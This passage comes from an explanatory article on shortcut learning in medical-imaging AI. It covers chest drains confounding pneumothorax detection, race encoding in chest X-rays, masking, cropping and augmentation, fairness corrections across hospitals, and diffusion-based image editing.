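Training on six times as many images raised the AUROC on images without drains by about 0.07 in both collections, presumably because the models got better at recognizing features of the lung. But the AUROC gap between images with and without drains narrowed only from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH images.

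Larger pneumothoraces are easier to see, but a difference in size probably doesn't fully explain why models can detect pneumothoraces better in patients with drains. In a Munich study, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) measured 677 pneumothoraces that affected one lung. Sizes were similar with and without a drain, with 28% of those with a drain wider than 2 cm, compared with 32% of the rest. Three of the four models they tested still detected the cases with drains much better, at every size.

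Training on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, instead of yes-or-no labels, hasn't removed the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on NIH images, using an adjusted precision score on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another collection, so it had little performance to lose. Reports probably preserve the link because radiologists describe the drain and the pneumothorax together. In one case in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), a model that explains its answers reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and cited the drain when asked for its evidence.

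A model's reliance on signs of treatment can also look like a difference between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) investigated why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. In a labelled sample from CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When they equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. They trained their networks with flips, small rotations and changes of scale, all of which leave a drain visible.

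The same researchers found that ECG cables may be a similar confounder for atelectasis. They grouped images by the network's embeddings and compared the groups with the best and worst predictions. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images they checked from the worst group showed ECG cables, compared with 10% from the best group. Like drains, ECG cables appear on patients who are already receiving care.

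### Which extra images would break the link

Rueckel and colleagues' test images show how strong the link between drains and pneumothorax can be:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax in one lung | 507 | 170 |
| No pneumothorax | 293 | 2,009 |

The odds of a pneumothorax are about 20 times as high with a drain as without one. Adding more images in the same proportions would not change this link, as in the two-hospital example.

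The useful additions are images of pneumothoraces without drains and images of drains without a pneumothorax. Adding about 840 of the first kind and 720 of the second would bring the share with a drain to about a third among images both with and without a pneumothorax, so a drain would no longer predict a pneumothorax. This would take roughly half as many new images as doubling the collection. Equalizing the shares with only one kind would take about 3,300 images of pneumothoraces without drains or about 5,700 of drains without a pneumothorax.

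Most large hospitals should have X-rays that show a pneumothorax without a drain, taken before treatment. They should also have X-rays that show a drain without a pneumothorax, which may come from patients whose lung has re-expanded or whose drain removes fluid. Labels on this second group need care because a little air may remain that is invisible on the X-ray, as Rueckel and colleagues point out.

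Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, got a similar effect from existing images. A clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The NIH training images had no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small public dataset, used it to label the images, and balanced the training samples across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax status. It also penalised the network for encoding drains. The partial correlation between the model's predictions and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On images without drains, the AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on a Vietnamese collection and from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya. The agent combined several changes, so the result doesn't show how much balancing contributed, but it is strong evidence that developers can greatly weaken this shortcut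 once someone has identified it.

Outlining the disease in training images can also help. Rueckel and colleagues compared a model trained on 297,541 images with one trained on a smaller set of 75,067, in which annotators had outlined the collapsed lung in every positive case. The model with more images remained strongly biased by drains. The model with outlines was less biased, but it still did better on cases with drains (AUROC 0.892) than on those without (0.831). The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the smaller set also came from more hospitals and included a few images from the hospital that supplied the test images. Outlines have the advantage that annotators don't need to know which confounders are present.

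### Correcting the score

If the doctor knows whether a patient has a drain, a developer can correct the model's output without changing the network. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images where all the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and none of the others did, and 0.226 where only the patients without a pneumothorax had a drain.

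Their correction treats the shortcut as a mistaken starting assumption. Suppose 75% of the training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, and 25% of those without a drain. The network has learned to start from odds of 3 to 1 for one group and 1 to 3 for the other. To put both groups on an equal footing, the developer divides the predicted odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for everyone else:

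| | Original probability | Original odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a drain | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Patient without a drain | 40% | 0.67 | 2 | 67% |

Kina and Petersen fitted a somewhat more flexible correction for each group, and the AUROC became 0.73 on both test sets. Such a correction doesn't reorder patients within a group, so the network must already have encoded some real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain's effect on its output had masked them.

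The correction can overshoot. With MedImageInsight, a foundation model whose embeddings were left unchanged, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on the reversed images but fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on the others. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images and most of the drain labels came from an imperfect detector.

The same method could adjust BRAF predictions for MSI, but it couldn't improve them within either MSI group. If a model recognises only MSI, as in the invented example, the adjusted scores would contain no information about BRAF.

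### Erasing a drain and erasing a tissue pattern

A chest drain is a foreign object, separate from the evidence of disease. In principle, software can paint it out of the image without changing the edge of the lung, and a radiologist can check the result. Other signs of treatment may remain, such as air under the skin or the position of a patient too ill to stand.

The MSI pattern is part of the tumour itself. Gustav and colleagues list its features as sheets of tumour cells with few glands, large numbers of immune cells, and pools of mucus. Mucus also helped their model predict BRAF mutations. Removing it from an image to hide MSI would therefore remove some of the evidence for BRAF as well, and nobody could say what the same tumour would have looked like with the BRAF mutation but without MSI. Recolouring or blurring the slide wouldn't separate the two either, because both affect the same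 cells.

Real tumours that have one change without the other are a better guide. In BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI, the pathologists noticed small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge, which may be a more specific sign. But these tumours are hard to find in large numbers. Gustav and colleagues found 39 among 645 patients, which suggests that a developer would have to test about 1,700 patients to find 100. For BMPR2, another gene whose mutations accompany MSI, they found three such tumours, so finding 100 would take more than 20,000 patients. Hospitals can't separate the two changes in a tumour the way they can separate a disease from its treatment by looking for X-rays taken before a drain went in.

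### When a correlated feature is legitimate

Gustav and colleagues argue that the MSI pattern is "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that it is part of the biology of these tumours. This description is reasonable, but whether a model should rely on the pattern depends on how the hospital wants to use the prediction.

A hospital that can't afford to test every tumour for BRAF mutations could use a model to choose which ones to test. In the invented example, a model that recognises only MSI would select 150 of the 1,000 tumours, including 75 of the 125 with mutations. That may be a good use of a limited budget if the doctors know the model will miss the 50 mutations in tumours without MSI. Both Gustav and colleagues and the University of Warwick see a role for such models in screening. But the model adds nothing if the hospital already tests every tumour for MSI. Using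 it to choose a BRAF drug without a DNA test would be worse, because half of the patients it selected wouldn't have the mutation.

The same reasoning applies to drains, even though they aren't part of the disease. A researcher looking for old cases of pneumothorax in an archive can reasonably use drains as a clue, but an emergency department looking for untreated patients can't, because its doctors already know who has a drain. The model that Zhao and colleagues' agent developed fits the second use. At its default threshold, it detects 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain and 55% in patients with one, and according to its instructions it isn't validated for patients who already have a drain.

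## Hiding race from chest X-ray models by distorting, masking and cropping

Software can mask a chest drain because a radiologist can point to it, but nobody has found the part of a chest X-ray that shows a patient's race. Radiologists guess race no better than chance, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, yet neural networks recognise it almost perfectly.

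Race in these studies is self-reported. It is a social category, not a sign of lung disease, but it is correlated with diagnoses in the data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that in MIMIC, the Boston collection, 27% of X-rays from White patients are labelled with pleural effusion, compared with 16% of those from Black patients. A model that fully exploited this difference would give a Black patient about half the odds of an effusion that it gave a White patient with the same signs in the lungs. Several groups have therefore tried to alter X-rays so that a model can't tell a patient's race.

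### Race in every part of the image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise race from chest X-rays in three US collections, each with more than 220,000 images. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.955 to 0.983 on the other two. A cue found at only one hospital would not work so well on other collections. Networks could also recognise race from chest CT scans, neck X-rays and, less accurately, mammograms.

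The researchers ruled out several explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, the recorded diagnoses with 0.61 at most, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. The networks did just as well on patients with no abnormal finding. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, but the AUROC for Black patients in MIMIC was still 0.96.

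Models could still predict patients' race from distorted chest X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and networks beat chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. A filter that kept only fine texture made the images unrecognisable as X-rays to the radiologists on the research team, but networks still predicted race well from them.

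Covering part of the image worked no better. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference to how well models predicted race, and models usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. They predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the full image. Compton and colleagues' networks could similarly recognise the hospital from a tiny crop. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making image models "colorblind" may be impossible.

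That conclusion is reasonable for removing race completely, but a developer may not need to go that far. These networks were trained to predict race. A network trained to find disease is less likely to learn to recognize race, and even if it encodes race, it may not use it. Blurring also lowered race recognition a lot, but it hides small signs of disease too. Any alteration should therefore be judged by whether it reduces race recognition more than disease detection.

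### Grey levels and imaging settings

Part of the race signal may come from how staff take the X-rays and how software processes them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe two findings that suggest this. Burns and colleagues (2023) recognised race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, with no anatomy visible. Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, especially view position, contributed heavily to race recognition.

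Gichoya and colleagues had presumed the opposite about MIMIC and CheXpert, the Stanford collection, because all patients in each had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same process. If Lotter is right, some of what looks like race is the difference between patients who can stand for an X-ray and those who can't. A developer can address this, for instance by comparing only images with the same view. According to the title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors also reduced underdiagnosis, in which a model labels an ill patient healthy.

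### Distorting the X-rays

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested data augmentation on 194,359 MIMIC X-rays from 44,953 patients. Their software rotated each image by up to 90 degrees either way, slanted it by up to 45 degrees, shrank it to as little as 40% of its size, and applied a fisheye distortion around a random point. These changes are far stronger than the small rotations and flips that most developers use. Networks trained to recognise patient characteristics had the following AUROCs:

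| Characteristic | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| White | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.899 | 0.818 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

The distortion hid a good deal of information about race and age but almost none about sex, probably because breast tissue remains visible however the image is turned or stretched. Wang and colleagues had equalised the histogram of every X-ray, which gives all images roughly the same mix of greys. A network could still recognise Black patients in the undistorted images with an AUROC of 0.954, so the count of grey levels that Burns and colleagues used can't be the only cue to race.

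The distortion worked fairly well, in that it impaired recognition of race more than recognition of disease. The average AUROC for ten X-ray findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724, an 8% loss of the models' advantage over guessing, compared with a 28% loss for recognising Black patients. Race was still easier to recognise than disease, which Wang and colleagues call alarming.

However, the networks in the right-hand column were both trained and tested on distorted images. A hospital would give its model ordinary X-rays, in which the race cues are intact. To see whether diagnostic models had learned to disregard these cues, the researchers tried to predict race, age and sex from the models' embeddings. The models trained on distorted images encoded less information about all three.

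The abstract reports that augmentation reduced the gap in error rates between racial groups by 5.45%, between age groups by 13.94% and between the sexes by 22.22%. These are relative changes in gaps that were mostly small, and the error rate was one of five measures. The table gives the average gap between groups before and after training on distorted images, with smaller numbers being fairer:

| Gap in | Race | Age | Sex |
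|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.055 → 0.052 | 0.208 → 0.179 | 0.027 → 0.021 |
| AUROC | 0.040 → 0.035 | 0.114 → 0.125 | 0.010 → 0.014 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 0.044 → 0.040 | 0.093 → 0.099 | 0.020 → 0.016 |
| Calibration (match between predicted and actual risk) | 0.015 → 0.018 | 0.031 → 0.023 | 0.013 → 0.007 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.063 → 0.058 | 0.183 → 0.197 | 0.025 → 0.021 |

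Ten of the 15 gaps narrowed and five widened, but the 95% intervals are very wide. For race, the gap in error rates had an interval of 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after. For age, the intervals were −0.060 to 0.476 before and −0.040 to 0.397 after. An improvement of 0.003 is hard to tell from noise, although overlapping intervals don't prove that nothing changed, because both models were tested on the same patients.

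The results also fit poorly with the idea that hiding a characteristic makes a model fairer. In relative terms, the gap in error rates shrank most for sex, which the networks could still recognise as well as before, and least for race, which had become much harder to recognise. Strong augmentation may instead have made the models a little more robust in general.

Wang and colleagues also tried distorting images only when the finished model was in use, which would let a hospital apply the method to a model it can't retrain. They made 12 altered copies of each X-ray and averaged the predictions. The racial gap in error rates fell to 0.047, but the gaps in precision widened for race (0.060), age (0.120) and sex (0.035).

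The effects looked much larger on 1,195 brain MRI scans, with milder distortion. The AUROC for recognising sex fell from 0.856 to 0.555. In models that detect Alzheimer's disease, the gap in error rates fell from 0.258 to 0.178 between the sexes and from 0.273 to 0.128 between age groups. I would not put much weight on these figures, because the test set had 243 scans and neither age nor sex had a statistically significant link with Alzheimer's in this dataset, so a model had little to gain from using either as a shortcut.

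### Masking and cropping to the lungs

Since the area outside the lungs reveals so much about race, a developer might remove it. Sutariya and Petersen compared two ways of doing so. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains both lungs, which keeps the heart and spine between them. The researchers also tried CLAHE, which evens out contrast in small tiles of the image.

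They trained a diagnostic network on 34,400 frontal X-rays from MIMIC, one per patient, and repeated the training five times for each method. Then they froze the network, trained a new last layer to predict race, and tested everything on MIMIC and on 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | Race, MIMIC | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
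| No alteration | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen's race score of 0.639 is much lower than the 0.826 that Wang and colleagues got from heavily distorted images, but the two scores measure different things. Wang's networks could adjust all their values to find race, so their score reflects how much information about race the image contains. Sutariya and Petersen trained a single new layer on the embedding of a network that had learned to diagnose, so their score reflects only what that layer can recover. Their task was also harder because it included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. A network trained from the start to find race would probably do very well on their unaltered images too.

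On CheXpert, masking reduced the race score's advantage over guessing by 46%, but it also reduced the diagnostic score's advantage by 19%. Cropping reduced the race score's advantage by 24% and the diagnostic score's by only 2%. This is a much better trade-off, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping.

Cropping may not have removed information about race from the model's embedding. Within MIMIC, race was as easy to predict from the cropped model's embedding as from the ordinary model's, and it was harder to predict only on CheXpert. The last layer that predicted race was trained on MIMIC, so its lower score on CheXpert may mean that the race cues looked different there, not that the embedding contained fewer of them. This is quite likely for masking, because the diagnoses also transferred badly.

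The method that hid race best did not produce the fairest diagnoses. On CheXpert, the average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was 0.078 with unaltered images, 0.079 with masking, 0.068 with cropping, and 0.071 with CLAHE, which did not hide race. These differences are small and come from only four methods, so they are weak evidence about whether hiding race makes diagnoses fairer. Sutariya and Petersen add that their baseline already included precautions, such as using only frontal images and augmenting them with small rotations and flips. Cropping might do more for a model without them.

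Masking probably harms diagnosis because models rely heavily on parts of the image outside the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions in 93,203 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained some networks on the full image, some on only the lungs, and some on everything except the lungs. The masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

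Networks trained and tested on the same kind of image detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93, regardless of which part of the image was missing. With the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the AUROC for pneumonia was still 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

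Some of this is legitimate, because an enlarged heart lies between the lungs and fluid from an effusion collects around their edges, where an exact outline may leave it visible. But a radiology resident with five years' experience found only two of 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view. The networks were mostly relying on something the resident couldn't recognise. Sourget and colleagues had trained them with rotations of up to 45 degrees, flips and changes of brightness, so those augmentations had not removed it.

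On full X-rays from the NIH collection, networks trained on images without lungs scored close to 0.5, as expected if they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But networks trained on exactly outlined lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. They had not been trained on full images, which may explain part of their failure. Sutariya and Petersen avoided that mismatch by masking the test images too, and masking still reduced their models' accuracy.

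A mask can also introduce a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot at which the nerve leaves the eye. Blacking out everything else raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.78. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible spot in the glaucoma images, the AUROC rose to 1.0, evidently because the network had learned to judge the spot's size. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do worse for some of them. Unlike such a mask, a rectangular crop doesn't trace the organ's outline.

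### Whether diagnostic models use race

Distorting, masking or cropping X-rays to hide race can make diagnoses fairer only if the models were using race. Predicting race from a frozen model's features is poor evidence that the model was using it. Glocker and colleagues showed this by applying the test to networks that could not have learned anything about race. On CheXpert, the AUROC for recognising Black patients was 0.78 with a diagnostic network trained on everyone and 0.79 with one trained only on White patients. A network trained only on everyday photographs also reached 0.78, and one with random weights reached 0.67. Much of the score therefore reflects how easily race can be recovered from almost any summary of an X-ray.

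Training on more images doesn't seem to remove information about race from a model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared an ordinary diagnostic network with a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, differences between racial groups were more pronounced in the foundation model's embeddings.

Glocker and colleagues also measured how often their model missed disease. In CheXpert, it labeled 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients as healthy. When they resampled the test set so that the groups had the same ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%, with no change to the model. The difference had come from the mix of patients in the test set.

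A difference remained for effusion in the resampled MIMIC test set, where the model detected 80% of effusions in Black patients and 85% in White patients, with false-positive rates of 16% and 22%. Both rates were lower for Black patients, as if the model applied a higher threshold for reporting effusion in them. A race shortcut would have this effect because effusions are rarer among Black patients in the training data. Label errors could also have this effect, and Glocker and colleagues suggest that some groups may have been misdiagnosed more often.

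They then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for disease was the same as before, and its features separated races along a different direction from the one that separated diseased from healthy patients, so they concluded that race probably isn't informative for these diagnoses. But their tables show that error rates changed. On the original MIMIC test set, the gap between White and Black patients in the share of effusions caught grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, and the gap in false alarms grew from 7 to 12. The evidence is limited because this was a single model that also had to learn sex, but it suggests that a network trained to encode race may start using it, and that the change can fail to show up in AUROC.

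*Shortcut testing*, or ShorT, the method Brown and colleagues used to study age and effusion, turns that kind of push into a systematic experiment. The network has a shared part, with adjustable values θ, and two last layers, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient characteristic. At each training step, the shared values change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{race}}\right)$$

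L is the loss for each task, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. When λ is zero, only the diagnosis task trains the shared part of the network. A positive λ makes the network encode race more strongly, and a negative λ makes it discard information about race. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, then checked, as they had for age, whether unfairness rose and fell with how strongly the networks encoded race.

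ShorT tests for a shortcut by changing how strongly a model encodes a patient's race and measuring the effect on its diagnoses, which gives better evidence than reading race from a frozen model. It found a shortcut for enlarged hearts in CheXpert. The more strongly a model encoded whether a patient was Black or White, the more its error rates differed between the two groups, with a rank correlation of 0.469. Some of the altered models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. ShorT doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does.

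The same researchers found the opposite result for acne. In their skin-image dataset, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the models encoded age strongly, and performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet changing how strongly the models encoded age had no significant effect on unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). The models may have done worse on older patients because acne looks different in them or because there were too few examples. The result was borderline, since a correlation of −0.224 counted as a shortcut for effusion.

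More reassuringly, Kim and colleagues found that foundation models encoded whether a patient was Black or White with an average AUROC of 0.83, but subtracting that information from the embedding lowered the AUROC for X-ray findings by only 0.0015. The average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was far larger, at 0.069, and models that depended more on race didn't have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how common each finding is in each group.

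Askari and Golnari (2026) got a different result in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* when they erased the linearly readable information about race, sex and age from the embeddings of two foundation models. Before the erasure, classifiers called ill patients under 40 healthy more often than ill patients in the largest age group. The erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, and from 13.6 to 10.1 for RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

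The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each group and compared the results. A group's AUROC stays the same if a model lowers every Black patient's score by the same amount, so removing that kind of shortcut would not have narrowed the gap they measured. Askari and Golnari could detect such a shortcut because they counted errors at fixed thresholds.

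Askari and Golnari's evidence on race itself is inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap barely changed (10.6 points to 9.6). They erased all three characteristics at once, so we can't tell from the results what removing race alone would do. The erasure was also incomplete. A small non-linear network could still predict race from RAD-DINO's embedding with an AUROC of 0.67, down from 0.80, and sex with an AUROC of 0.99. Both models encoded sex strongly, yet the gap between men and women was close to zero before and after erasure, which makes sex the study's clearest case of encoding without harm.

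### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC to test whether a correction made at one hospital holds at another. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. The researchers measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the share of ill patients that a model missed, comparing groups by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

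Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have wider gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.71 for race in models predicting effusion and 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding". This is weaker evidence than ShorT provides, because the settings that change a model's encoding can also change its errors directly. Still, both approaches indicate that some models use patient characteristics as shortcuts.

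Yang and colleagues tried two main kinds of correction. One gives extra weight to groups that are small or on which the model performs poorly. The other, adversarial training, penalises the network when a second network can predict the characteristic from its embedding. Both worked on new images from the Boston hospital. Ordinary models' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. The corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUROC.

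The corrections had a drawback that AUROC doesn't measure. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. A predicted risk of 30% could then correspond to different actual risks in young and old patients. When a disease is more common in one group, no imperfect model can equalise both error rates and calibration. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier workshop paper on this work, raises the question of whether removing such shortcuts is beneficial at all.

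The fairness often disappeared at other hospitals. The researchers tested the MIMIC models on five other collections and looked at 16 combinations of task and characteristic. In every combination, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, with sex and race combined). It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more. Where it was negative, the fairest model in Boston would tend to be one of the less fair models elsewhere.

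This is probably because a correction that equalises error rates is fitted to a particular mix of patients, diseases and imaging practices. If young patients at the next hospital are sicker, or if its labels follow different rules, the same correction can be too large or too small. A model that encodes less information about the characteristic has less information that it could misapply at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues found that models with weaker encoding were often the fairest at new hospitals. In an MIT News article about the study, Trafton reports that adversarially trained models held up slightly better there than those corrected by weighting groups.

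Hiding a characteristic from a model can therefore be worthwhile, even though it doesn't reliably make the model fair within one hospital. Yang and colleagues advise hospitals to test any model they buy on their own patients. Testing for racial fairness requires records of patients' race, which many collections lack. Of the six in the study, only MIMIC and CheXpert include them, so the researchers could check a correction for racial unfairness made in Boston at just one other place.

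## Painting out or balancing known artefacts

Signs of race are spread across a chest X-ray, but some confounders occupy one clearly outlined area. Many skin photographs in the public ISIC archive show a coloured calibration patch beside the mole. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. A classifier that labels every image with a patch "benign" would be right about all 8,973. An audit such as G-AUDIT needs a record of which images have patches, but here software can find them because their colours are so unlike skin.

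### Erasing and inserting patches

Nauta and colleagues reused another group's outlines of the coloured patches. That group had divided each image into small regions and picked out those whose colour was far from the average skin tone. Nauta and colleagues erased the patches by *inpainting*, in which a network fills a hole in an image with plausible pixels. They trained the network on patch-free photographs with random oval holes near the edges, so it learned to fill holes with skin. They also enlarged each outline slightly, because a leftover rim of colour could lead the network to redraw the patch.

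For the opposite test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch covered part of the mole, which left 361. They ran both tests on an ordinary classifier and on one retrained after they had erased the patches from the training images:

| Test images | Correct, original model | Correct, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
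| The same images, patch erased | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Erasing the patches changed the original model's prediction for 21.1% of the benign images, so most of these predictions did not depend on the patches alone. Inserting a patch changed its prediction for 69.5% of the malignant images, which is the more dangerous error. Retraining reduced these figures to 0.6% and 33.5%.

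Retraining therefore solved the problem for benign moles but only halved it for malignant ones. Inpainting the same spots with skin had little effect, so the pasted patches weren't hiding anything important. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were unfamiliar to the retrained model. Erasing a confounder from the training data stops a model from learning to rely on it, but also removes the examples from which the model could learn to ignore it. Pasting patches at random into benign and malignant training images would supply such examples, though Nauta and colleagues didn't try this.

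Inpainting can also introduce a new confounder. Only benign training images had inpainted patches, so a network could learn to associate inpainted skin with benign moles. Nauta and colleagues saw no strong sign of this, but their results contain a hint of it. When they inpainted random spots in patch-free test images, the retrained model's detection of malignant moles fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, while the original model's fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. They suggest including randomly inpainted images in training if the problem arises.

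### Editing an X-ray with a generative model

Filling a small hole with skin is fairly easy. Removing a collapsed lung from an X-ray while leaving the drain in place means redrawing anatomy, and researchers now do this with *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise. Editing works roughly like this:

1. Developers add random noise to real X-rays in many small steps. With $x_0$ for the original image, ε for the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ for a number that shrinks towards zero, the image after t steps is

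$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

2. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and a text description, such as the radiologist's summary.
3. To edit an X-ray, the program adds noise to it and records what it would need to retrace its steps to the original.
4. It then removes the noise step by step under a new description, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process". At each step it predicts the noise with and without the text and exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

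$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no text}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{no text}})$$

An image editor trained on the same confounded X-rays as the diagnostic model can learn the same spurious correlations. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three public collections. When they used it with an existing whole-image editing method to remove a pneumothorax, the chest drain disappeared too. Removing signs of COVID-19 also removed the letters that mark left and right. Erasing a drain could likewise remove the pneumothorax, leaving an image labelled "pneumothorax" that no longer shows one.

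RadEdit limits this with two masks. The text affects only the area inside an *edit mask*, drawn around the pneumothorax. The program restores the original image at every step inside a *keep mask*, drawn around the drain. The rest of the X-ray can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. The masks for this test came from human annotations, because a method that drew its own masks often included the drain in the area to be edited. Masking also works only when the confounder and the disease are mostly in different places, so it couldn't separate the MSI tissue pattern from signs of a BRAF mutation.

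Pérez-García and colleagues used the edited images to test models, not to train them. Their pneumothorax collection had only 16 real test images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing added 628 more. A model trained on that collection correctly classified 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Poor editing can't explain most of the drop, because a model trained on other data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain scored 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones.

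*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added diseases to real chest X-rays by text instruction, without masks. Training on the edited images raised AUROC by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. But radiologists who checked 800 edited images found unrequested enlarged hearts in 35% to 50% of images for most instructions, and in 92% when the instruction was to add fluid in the lungs. The 92% is partly realistic, because heart failure often causes both. Each edit also added only one disease on purpose, and training on these images replaced the original shortcut with a milder one in the opposite direction, in which the model tended to under-predict a finding when another was present.

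A classifier can also use a disease as a shortcut for detecting a device. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier kept detecting medical devices after an image editor had erased them, probably because devices and pleural effusion appeared together in its training data. Adding edited images to the training set corrected this.

Image editors have become more reliable since then. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) trained a program to predict its own mask. Of 2,400 edits, 93.5% made the requested change without altering another finding or spoiling the image. About one in 15 failed, so anyone who trains on such images needs to check a sample.

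### Separating the confounder inside the network

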